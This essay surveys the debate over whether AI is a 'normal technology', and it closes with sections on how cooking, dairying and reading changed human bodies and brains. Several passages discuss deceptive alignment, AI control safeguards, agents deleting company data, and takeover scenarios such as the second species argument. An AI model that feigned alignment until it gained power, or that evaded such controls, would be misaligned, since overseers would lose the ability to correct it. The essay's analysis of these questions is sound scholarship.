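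"AI as Normal Technology" recommends controlling AI with methods that engineers already use. An organisation can audit a system before deploying it, give it access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and call in a person when it behaves oddly. The paper doesn't propose that a person approve every action, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful competitor. It also recommends placing most defences against criminals outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the paper favours putting more effort into email filters than into teaching models to refuse.

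"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. The paper argues that no organisation would give a system that much authority before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. For example, if a robot sent out for paperclips robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

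But a system that behaved well only until it had power would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and note that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. They may be right, but past technologies give little support for this view. Volkswagen's engineers designed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, whereas an AI system might deceive its developers without anyone having intended it.

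Narayanan and Kapoor favour a general policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks that nobody can predict. They recommend, for example, that governments require firms to report AI failures, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to confine powerful AI to a few organisations through licences or bans on freely available models. They argue that, if AI is normal, such measures would concentrate power in a few companies and leave many products exposed to the same flaws. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which come from people using AI for their own ends.

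Narayanan and Kapoor think that many measures, such as making AI developers more transparent, would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. But they admit that some policies would help in one case and do harm in the other. Freely available models would spread power more widely if AI is normal, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They advise governments to promote such models cautiously and to be ready to change course.

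"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a large omission, because armies have strong reasons to let machines act faster than a person could, and market forces and safety regulators constrain armies much less than they constrain companies.

They also say nothing about what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is sensible, but it means they take no position on whether machines will eventually replace humans as the most capable decision-makers. They claim only that this will not happen within the period they think anyone can foresee.

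### A weak claim or a strong one

Many readers took "normal" to mean mundane, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their September 2025 guide partly to correct them. In it, they reduce their thesis to the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many opportunities to shape the result. They call this "a very weak claim" and note that many readers find it almost tautological. They write that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", but they feared that this would not convey their opposition to treating AI as exceptional.

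The claim that AI has no effect until people use it is almost tautological, so it cannot support a forecast that change will take decades. Someone could accept it and still expect people to use AI for nearly everything within three years. The claim also doesn't show that AI will be easy to control, yet the guide includes the remark that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which would be odd if they had claimed very little. The timetable and the optimism about control are strong claims that need their own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this when they point out that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

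Proponents of this view expect more change than the word "normal" may suggest. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader took Narayanan's comments to mean that AI systems would gradually become able, over a few decades, to substitute for humans in much of what they do. The reader thought that, if so, "normal" was the wrong word. Mounk told Narayanan that even something on the scale of electricity feels "pretty abnormal".

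In the keynote, Narayanan went further and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI on that scale is transformative AI by Karnofsky's definition. A person can therefore hold the normal-technology view and still expect transformative AI, as long as they expect the transformation to be slow and people to stay in control.

### The exception for self-improving AI

In his keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed up development further.

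This looks like a large concession, because self-improvement is what *AI 2027* predicts will break the historical pattern. The tone also differs from that of the guide, where Narayanan and Kapoor said that their reasoning would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They did admit in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case.

The exception may not be remote either. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI cannot yet develop its own successor without human help, but might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in making them seem powerful, and more code does not necessarily mean better research. But the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe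 matter least inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready.

Narayanan replies that people confuse four different things: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He denies that any one of them automatically leads to the others.

He points out that "self-improvement" could mean very little. A model might propose thousands of small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, a faster version of what researchers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. He expects the modest kind to come first, because AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, but nobody has a clear test for creativity. He calls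 his views on creativity hypotheses. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades if firms and regulators did the slow work of integrating them. A better model would not remove the need for that work. Superintelligence would also face obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medicine may need trials on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes a precise weather forecast a year ahead impossible, however intelligent the forecaster.

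These are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement would transform everything at once. They are stronger for medicine and other fields that require patients, factories or new laws than for software and mathematics, where a computer can do most of the testing itself. But they are no longer really arguments from history. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that AI would probably take decades because electricity, computers and the internet all had. Narayanan has since conceded that history cannot settle the matter alone, though not that a break from the pattern is likely. If a break is possible, the precedents cannot show that it won't occur, and the case depends on whether the particular obstacles are as hard to overcome as he thinks.

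Narayanan's position on control has also become more openly political. He argues that a world in which AI systems own and run companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned, so people should prevent it. He is responding to some people who worry that this will happen and hope that alignment will make the systems benevolent. He says prevention will take hard political work and is not guaranteed to succeed.

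### Large models as cultural technologies

Four scholars reject the idea of AI as a separate species even more firmly: the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, the sociologist who studied citations with Chu. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They think large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated.

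Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording did. AI is also compared to social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies. When the price of flour rises, a baker can respond sensibly without knowing about the failed harvest behind it, because the market has condensed what many people know into one number and discarded the details. Bureaucracies do something similar when they sort people into categories such as "unemployed". In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell describes large language models as another such technology. Training condenses a vast body of human writing into numbers that the model uses to predict the next word.

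Farrell thinks the normal-technology view is closer to the truth than *AI 2027*, but insists that his own view is not a compromise between the two. He complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have little to say about how AI will affect society. He also differs from them on why new technologies spread slowly, arguing that it is partly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

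Farrell borrows Shalizi's idea that the "Singularity", the moment when runaway technology overturns all the old rules, already happened, in the form of the industrial revolution. Farrell thinks it is still going on. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) places AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution". If they are right, AI continues a historical pattern that was never normal.

The comparison with markets also creates a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. In his keynote, Narayanan likens future office workers to crane operators, who control the machine while it does the heavy lifting, but nobody operates a market that way. Farrell describes markets and bureaucracies as vast, impersonal systems that can ruin people without being able to care. If AI resembles them, people could lose control of it even if it never becomes intelligent. The loss could be gradual, through institutions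 that each seemed useful at the time.

The cultural-technology view has its own difficulty with AI agents, which can take actions, as a library cannot. Narayanan mentions agents that have deleted a company's data. Farrell could reply that bureaucracies also act without having a mind, for example when they evict a family. But every bureaucracy so far has consisted of people, who could refuse an order.

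## The view that AI breaks the historical pattern

If Farrell is right, people have lived for centuries among large impersonal systems that do some of their thinking for them. On the exceptionalist view, advanced AI still differs in kind from everything before it, because it can replace human thought and act on its own. People who hold this view tend to combine several arguments. At least four are worth separating, because they rest on different premises and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

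### Substitution

*AI is Not Normal Technology* relies mainly on the claim that every earlier technology complemented thinking, while AI emulates it and can therefore simulate almost any kind of labour. On this view, people kept finding new work alongside new tools because the tools made human thinking more useful. That record would be a poor guide to the effects of a tool that can do the thinking without them.

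The premise that earlier tools only complemented human thinking is false as it stands. A pocket calculator does long division itself, so the user's own skill at it stops mattering. Machines took over the whole occupation of human computers, and clocks replaced the judgement of people who once estimated the hour from the sun. Bureaucracies went furthest in replacing judgement. In a pension office, one clerk checks the applicant's age, another checks the contributions, and a rule written years earlier fixes the payment, so possibly nobody in the office has thought about whether the applicant ought to get the money.

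A weaker premise is still defensible, namely that AI would be new if it chose the steps as well as performing them, on most subjects, without people doing the work. A calculator performs a step that somebody has already chosen, and the user still has to see that the problem calls for division. A bureaucracy can take over judgement on almost any subject, but it has to employ people to do it. Whether AI will meet all these conditions depends on how much work it eventually takes over, and calling it an emulator of thought doesn't settle that.

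Narayanan thinks there will always be some work left for people. In a note on a chart in which Anthropic tracks the automation of its own research, he predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He gives programming as an example. Many teams, he says, have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. A year earlier, many people had expected that this level of automation would make output explode and engineers unnecessary.

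That is decent evidence that a machine can take over the most visible part of a job without taking over the whole job. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because "the work between the tasks" is more or less whatever AI cannot yet do, and Narayanan's prediction gives no way to tell how much of it there will be in twenty years. He admits that the precedent is no guarantee.

### The source of inventions

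I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, set out a different argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

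The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies because it would speed up progress in all other fields. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Steam engines, vaccines and semiconductors all came from human intelligence. A better steam engine helps with whatever needs steam, while a machine that supplied intelligence would help develop all kinds of technology. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

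*AI is Not Normal Technology* asks Narayanan and Kapoor where they think technology came from, if not from intelligence. The question is fair, and intelligence did produce the earlier technologies, but it also needed the accumulated knowledge and equipment that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. If those are in short supply, they can limit technological progress however much intelligence is available.

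Earlier inventions such as writing and printing also sped up invention, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology includes prompting further invention. But none of these technologies removed the need for human inventors. Printing let a chemist in one town read the results of a chemist in another, but the chemists still had to do the research. If AI could do research without people, the number of researchers would, for the first time, depend on how many computers people built rather than on how many people there were.

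Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen at any identifiable moment. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that AI development already relies heavily on AI and that they expect the share to keep rising gradually. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its model has no jumps either, but that gradual change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

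Narayanan makes a better objection in the same note on Anthropic's chart. He says individual researchers have been getting more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas. If he is right, research is short of original ideas and good judgement about them, and a large supply of competent machine researchers might not help much. He suspects it is too early to tell.

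Good's argument doesn't depend on machines having aims of their own. A system that only answered engineers' questions could set off the process if its answers were good enough.

### Agency

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. A bomb doesn't choose its target, and a printing press neither writes books nor decides which ones to print. Earlier inventions added to human power because people decided how to use them, but a technology that makes the decisions could take power away from people.

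A related argument is that AI is unpredictable. In his Prospect column *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor but objects to the word "normal". When he learned to program more than forty years ago, a surprising result meant that the programmer had made a mistake. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, so companies attach hidden instructions to each query to correct the faults they know about. For roughly a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with debunked claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that an engineer had bungled one of these hidden instructions, though her evidence came partly from Grok, which could have made it up.

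If Tufekci is right, Grok wasn't deciding anything, because a person had written the instruction. In any case, unpredictability isn't enough for agency, since the weather is unpredictable and has none. The novelty Harari describes is also not entirely new, because people have long depended on things that choose. A sheepdog picks which sheep to chase, and many rulers hired mercenaries who chose to loot towns they weren't supposed to. Harari can still say that no manufactured thing has made choices before. That matters because an AI system, unlike a good sheepdog, can be copied a million times overnight.

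AI's unpredictability matters more to whether it is dangerous than to whether it is an agent. Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks it is abnormally hazardous because its capabilities surprise even its developers, and that governments may need extraordinary powers to restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they oppose such powers, but concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change how it works. The slow adoption they predict therefore gives no protection against misuse, so they have to rely on society's defences.

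Those who see AI as normal technology can best answer Harari by pointing to the safeguards they recommend, since a system decides only what people let it decide. Exceptionalists reply that people will be careless or malicious. In 2023 an anonymous developer set up a bot called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It posted threats on Twitter and did almost no harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks readers to imagine the same experiment with the AI of 2030. It also imagines someone asking an AI system for a coffee, and the system starting a coffee business to deliver it.

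In both examples, the machine supplies the means to achieve a person's aim. This is a better argument than Harari's because it depends on how capable the system is and how much access it has, which people can measure and limit, rather than on whether a machine can really want or originate anything. Narayanan accepts that the limits could fail, and says that the balance of agency between people and machines "can break" in a fully closed loop of AI improving AI.

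### The comparison with other species

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), observes that humans owe their position among the animals to their minds rather than their strength. If they built something with greater mental abilities than their own, they would give up that position, and he thinks that without a very good plan they should expect to lose control as well. Nick Bostrom makes a similar point about gorillas, whose survival now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, though few of the humans responsible bear them any ill will.

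Richard Ngo calls this the "second species argument" in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) and lists four conditions that would have to hold for the outcome to be bad. People would have to build AI much more intelligent than themselves, the systems would have to be autonomous and pursue large-scale goals, those goals would have to conflict with human ones, and the systems would have to gain control of humanity's future as a result. Someone can accept the comparison with gorillas and still reject any of these conditions.

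The comparison shows that being here first gives a species no security. But it is a single case, and what it is evidence for is less clear than it looks. A lone human without tools is no match for a leopard. Humans got ahead by inheriting knowledge and working together, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. On their account, people can absorb AI into their own abilities too.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true only by definition. If we measure a person plus AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person, and no machine could ever get ahead. AI systems can already use tools, and developers trained them on human writing. Machines may therefore come to share the inherited knowledge and co-operation that put humans ahead of gorillas.

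The gorillas also had no say in what humans would be like, whereas developers choose what an AI system learns from, test it, and can decline to release it. That makes the relationship a bit more like breeding dogs than like being overtaken by a rival ape. This bears on Ngo's premise about conflicting goals, which seems to me the most promising part of the argument to challenge.

 It is only as reassuring as the developers' ability to tell what goals they have produced.

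### Reasoning from continuity

A quick reply to all four arguments is that people have announced breaks in history many times and have nearly always been wrong, so they are probably wrong about AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this reasoning, taken to its limit, would mean that no change could ever be greater than those people have already seen. The essay quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a little river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one.

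The rule of judging new technologies by earlier ones has failed before. An observer in 1700 who reasoned from earlier inventions would not have expected anything like the industrial revolution, and a forager who reasoned the same way would have ruled out cities. Listing earlier technologies that were normal therefore doesn't prove that AI is. The essay adds that a change can be slow and foreseen and still be of a new kind, as when a tadpole becomes a frog.

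Lucretius gives exceptionalists only limited support, because the existence of larger rivers doesn't show that this river is one of them. An enthusiast could have used the same argument for airships or virtual reality, so it doesn't distinguish AI from other technologies. It shows that a break is possible, but exceptionalists need evidence about AI in particular to show that the chance is high, and the four arguments try to supply it. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor make a similarly limited claim for their own side, calling their framework a "historically grounded default" against which readers can compare exceptionalist accounts.

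The AI Futures Project gives an example in which the default expectation of slow change failed. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Base-raters" held that most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. "Growthers" extrapolated from how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan. The growthers were right, but they had figures for that virus, which was already past containment in a closely connected world. The group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. AI has steep curves too, but people still disagree about what a rising score on an AI test means, while the meaning of an infection count is obvious.

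### Alexander on superintelligence

Good's argument and the comparison of species both refer to machines more intelligent than people, so both are in doubt if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project draws on a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They argued that size has no single measure, so it is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. If weight is the test, a hot-air balloon might have negative size. They added that a person standing on top of a train is larger than the train alone, so perhaps people should ask only how machines add to human size.

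A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Einstein. Anyone who had only ever met tree shrews would need to know about that first difference before meeting Mozart.

The parody refutes the argument from vagueness, since a word can lack an exact scale and still have clear cases, but it doesn't show that AI will be a clear case. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, height, weight and volume. An AI system that was far better than any mathematician but couldn't be trusted to run a shop would be more like the snake, which exceeds a person in only some dimensions. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that they care about control, and that a driver controls a train without being larger than it. That position is reasonable,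 but it concedes that AI could be more intelligent than the people controlling it.

Superintelligence might make sense as an idea and still be impossible, if the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do. Alexander also argues against this by pointing to apparent limits that were later passed. He suggests that in 1980 people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them with statistical tools did better again. Alexander compares treating the current record as the ceiling to watching the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. He admits that forecasting, at least, might really be near its limit. A commenter who broadly agreed with him pointed out that records also tend to fall by smaller and smaller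 amounts, and that the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* is not exponentially bigger than the *Titanic*.

Alexander's fallback argument is that even if no machine could surpass the brightest humans, people might still face machines that match them, run many times faster, and exist in whatever numbers anyone chose to produce. Unlike the dispute over surpassing humans, this argument rests on speed and number, which have clear units. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that speed seldom matters, and a thousand tireless machine lawyers would indeed still have to wait for a judge, but machines working in mathematics or software would have little to wait for.

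### The joint article

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* to write down what they agreed on. They published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

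They agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that within a few years it will probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmark tests of AI ability. They also agree that it may still fail at mundane tasks, and none of them would be very surprised if an AI system still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The forecast about science already looks doubtful, because *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that OpenAI announced one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

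On policy, they agree that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that developers should be more open about safety. They also agree that it would be dangerous for a company to secretly use AI to improve its AI very rapidly, whether or not they think this is possible.

The two camps' most important agreement is that AI will broadly be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. The Asterisk article defines strong AGI roughly as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and co-ordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. When machines took over tasks in the past, people moved to new ones, but strong AGI would by definition also be better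 than people at moving to new tasks.

This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position less than it may seem, because it follows mostly from the definition. It also gives their view a much-needed test. They accept that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful, but they think it could remain helpful in the meantime if strong AGI arrives slowly. The exceptionalist view also becomes conditional, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen claim that AI will become abnormal, perhaps somewhat before strong AGI, not that it already is.

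What remains between them is mostly about how AI could get that far:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Where would strong AGI come from? | Long use in the real world, which limits the pace | AI laboratories, with rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research |
| When? | Not soon; people will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Median estimates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively |
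| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can do the job | Some are important evidence about the automation of AI research |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Largely, by other safeguards | Only while AI is fairly weak |

The dates on the right had recently moved. When *AI 2027* came out, seven months earlier, the three medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031.

Both camps promised to keep working together on measurements that would show early which future is coming. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) argues for testing AI on long real-world tasks that benchmarks cannot cover. The paper bears directly on the dispute about what benchmark scores mean, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are not among its eighteen authors.

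## Whether earlier technologies changed human bodies and minds

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power depends on the historical claim that technology has made people enormously more capable while their biology has hardly changed. Biologists, archaeologists and psychologists have tested parts of this claim, mostly without AI in mind. Whether it holds depends a good deal on the timescale. A practice can alter a population's genes over hundreds of generations, and it can alter one person's brain within months, though the change to the brain isn't inherited.

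### Cooking

Natural selection favours traits that suit a population's surroundings, and people make many of their own surroundings. If a practice lasts for many generations and people differ genetically in how well they do under it, the genes that suit it will become more common. Those genes may also make the practice more rewarding, so that people do more of it, which strengthens the selection. Gene-culture coevolution can form this kind of feedback loop without anyone intending it.

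Cooking may be the oldest case. The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham argued in *Catching Fire* (2009) that it produced *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that appeared nearly two million years ago with smaller teeth, a larger brain and apparently a smaller gut than earlier species. Heat softens food and makes starch and protein easier to digest, so the same meal provides more energy for less work. Wrangham argued that a species with a reliable supply of cooked food no longer needed big teeth and a long gut, and could use the energy it saved for its brain. He points out that people today do badly without cooking. In a German survey of raw-food eaters published in 1999, about 30 per cent of the women under 45 had partly or wholly stopped menstruating, although they could buy good food all year round.

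That is decent evidence that humans now depend on cooked food, but it doesn't show when the dependence began. The oldest fairly secure traces of fire at a place where people lived, in Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, are about a million years old. Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa (2011) reviewed the European sites and found no convincing sign of habitual fire use before about 400,000 years ago. Wrangham can reply that small open-air fires leave little behind, which is true, but he could say the same about a gap of any length.

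Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman (2016) offered another explanation for the small teeth. They measured how hard volunteers had to chew raw goat meat and root vegetables, and estimated that an early human who ate a fair amount of meat, sliced it, and pounded the roots would have needed about a quarter less chewing force. If they are right, technology still changed the human face, but through stone tools used to slice and pound food.

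### Milk

Dairying is much better dated. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the milk sugar lactose, and most people stop making it in childhood. In some populations, a gene variant lets people keep making it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, roughly a third of people today can drink milk throughout their lives without stomach trouble.

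The usual explanation is that herders who could digest milk were better fed and had more children, and their descendants relied more on milk, which made the variant even more useful. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) tested this account using 6,899 animal fat residues from broken pots at 554 archaeological sites. Milk fat and meat fat differ in their carbon isotopes, so the share of pots with milk fat gives a rough measure of how much milk people used in each place and period. The study compared these figures with DNA from nearly 1,800 prehistoric people. It also examined the health of about 337,000 living Britons in the UK Biobank, a large medical database.

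European farmers used milk from the beginning, when almost none of them had the genetic variant that lets adults digest fresh milk properly. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. During the several thousand years before it spread, farmers could have made cheese or yoghurt, which contain less lactose.

The variant also didn't spread faster where people used more milk. When the team let the strength of selection vary with the share of pots containing milk residue, their model fitted the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection. Data from living people don't support the virtuous circle either. About 92 per cent of the Britons without the variant mainly use cow's milk, against 93 per cent of those with it, and the variant makes no meaningful difference to how long they live or how many children they have.

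Evershed and colleagues suggest that famine and disease made milk more harmful to prehistoric people who lacked the variant. Diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving, and a family that had run out of other food was more likely to drink its milk fresh. In crowded settlements with many infections, milk would have made sick people lose even more fluid. The team used population swings as a stand-in for famine and settlement density as one for disease, estimating both from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable if selection varied with population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density.

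Those ratios are weaker evidence than they sound because they only compare one model with another, and researchers can't tell from a skeleton whether someone died from drinking milk. Sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than milk use did. That would fit an older theory about vitamin D and calcium, but sunlight varies with latitude, and so do many other things that could explain the pattern.

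The timescale is better established. The team call lactase persistence the most strongly selected single-gene trait of the past 10,000 years in Europe and many other regions, and estimate its advantage across their whole sample at 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per generation of 28 years. With simple compounding at 1.4 per cent, a variant would take about 330 generations, or some 9,000 years, to spread from 1 per cent of a population to half of it.

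A practice can also last for millennia without changing the relevant gene much. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, describe how variants for lactase persistence spread in several parts of Eurasia and Africa. But *Precision nutrition across climates* cites Central Asian herders as an example of people who consume a lot of dairy and lack the trait. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that researchers still cannot properly explain such cases. Fermentation and gut bacteria may each be part of the answer.

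### What reading does to the brain

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so the brain has had little chance to evolve a part specifically for reading. Yet all practised readers have a patch of cortex, low down towards the back of the left hemisphere, that responds strongly to written words. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks that learning to read "recycles" tissue that evolved to recognise other things. If so, learning to read might weaken some other visual ability.

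Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults while they looked at pictures and text and listened to speech. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Most earlier scans had compared people who went to school with people who didn't, which mixed the effects of reading with those of everything else school teaches. Including the 22 late learners allowed the team to separate these effects.

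The word area responded much more strongly to strings of letters in better readers, and reading ability accounted for almost half of the variation in this response between people. A region that handles the sounds of speech responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in people who could not read. Even the first stage of vision in the cortex responded more to horizontal patterns in readers, perhaps because the Roman alphabet runs horizontally. Nearly all of these effects also appeared in adults who had learned to read late.

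In the word area, faces produced a slightly weaker response in readers than in illiterates from similar social backgrounds, mainly among those who had learned to read as children. But the spot that responded most to faces in each person was unaffected. Dehaene and colleagues left it to later research to test whether the readers were worse at recognising faces. The study included only ten illiterates, so even the finding of a weaker response needed checking.

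Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned a larger sample in northern India, made up of more than ninety adults who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019). If reading pushed other things out, the areas that respond to faces, houses and tools should have been smaller or in a different place in readers, but they were neither. Readers' early visual areas responded more strongly to both text and other images, and their brains handled text and faces in more similar ways than illiterates' brains did.

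*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* reports an experiment that points in the same direction. The experiment randomly assigned five-year-olds to lessons in reading or spoken language. The reading lessons changed how the children's visual cortex responded, but there was no clear trade-off between responses to words and responses to other images. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of adults whose lives have differed in many ways, though children who have just begun to read might not yet show a trade-off that takes years to develop.

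Reading may still interfere with one visual habit, the natural tendency to treat mirror images as the same thing. This tendency helps people recognise a cup from either side but makes it harder to tell b from d. The editorial *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* suggests that literacy affects only the visual skills that get in the way of reading. It also cites a large study of children that found no effect of reading on general tests of visual skill.

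Learning to read changes the brain quickly. *The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) followed ten six-year-olds, scanned six or seven times before and during their first year at school, and found that a response to written words emerged within months. *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates* (Skeide, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) found changes deeper in the brain as well in adults who were learning to read. A member of the team said in Scientific American's *For the illiterate adult, learning to read produces enormous brain changes* that a few months of lessons had been enough.

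### London taxi drivers

To get a licence, a London taxi driver has to memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks within six miles of Charing Cross. This is known as "the Knowledge" and usually takes three or four years. Drivers who have learned it tend to have more grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. But people with an unusual hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers.

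In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned 79 trainee London taxi drivers at the start of their training. Three or four years later, they rescanned 39 who had qualified and 20 who had failed or given up. They also compared them with 31 men who never trained. The groups had begun with similar intelligence, memory and brains. By the end, the back of the hippocampus had grown in every man who qualified, while neither of the other groups showed any significant change.

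This rules out the idea that the drivers' brains were different from the start. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because the men who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week and those who failed for about 17. Woollett and Maguire also allow that those who qualified may have been born with more adaptable brains. The men who failed were also better than the untrained men at judging distances between London landmarks, so they had evidently learned a good deal about London without any brain growth that a scanner could detect.

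More grey matter does not necessarily mean more brain cells. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a study that counted neurons in the hippocampal region of men who had died without dementia and found no difference between those with at most four years of schooling and those with at least eight.

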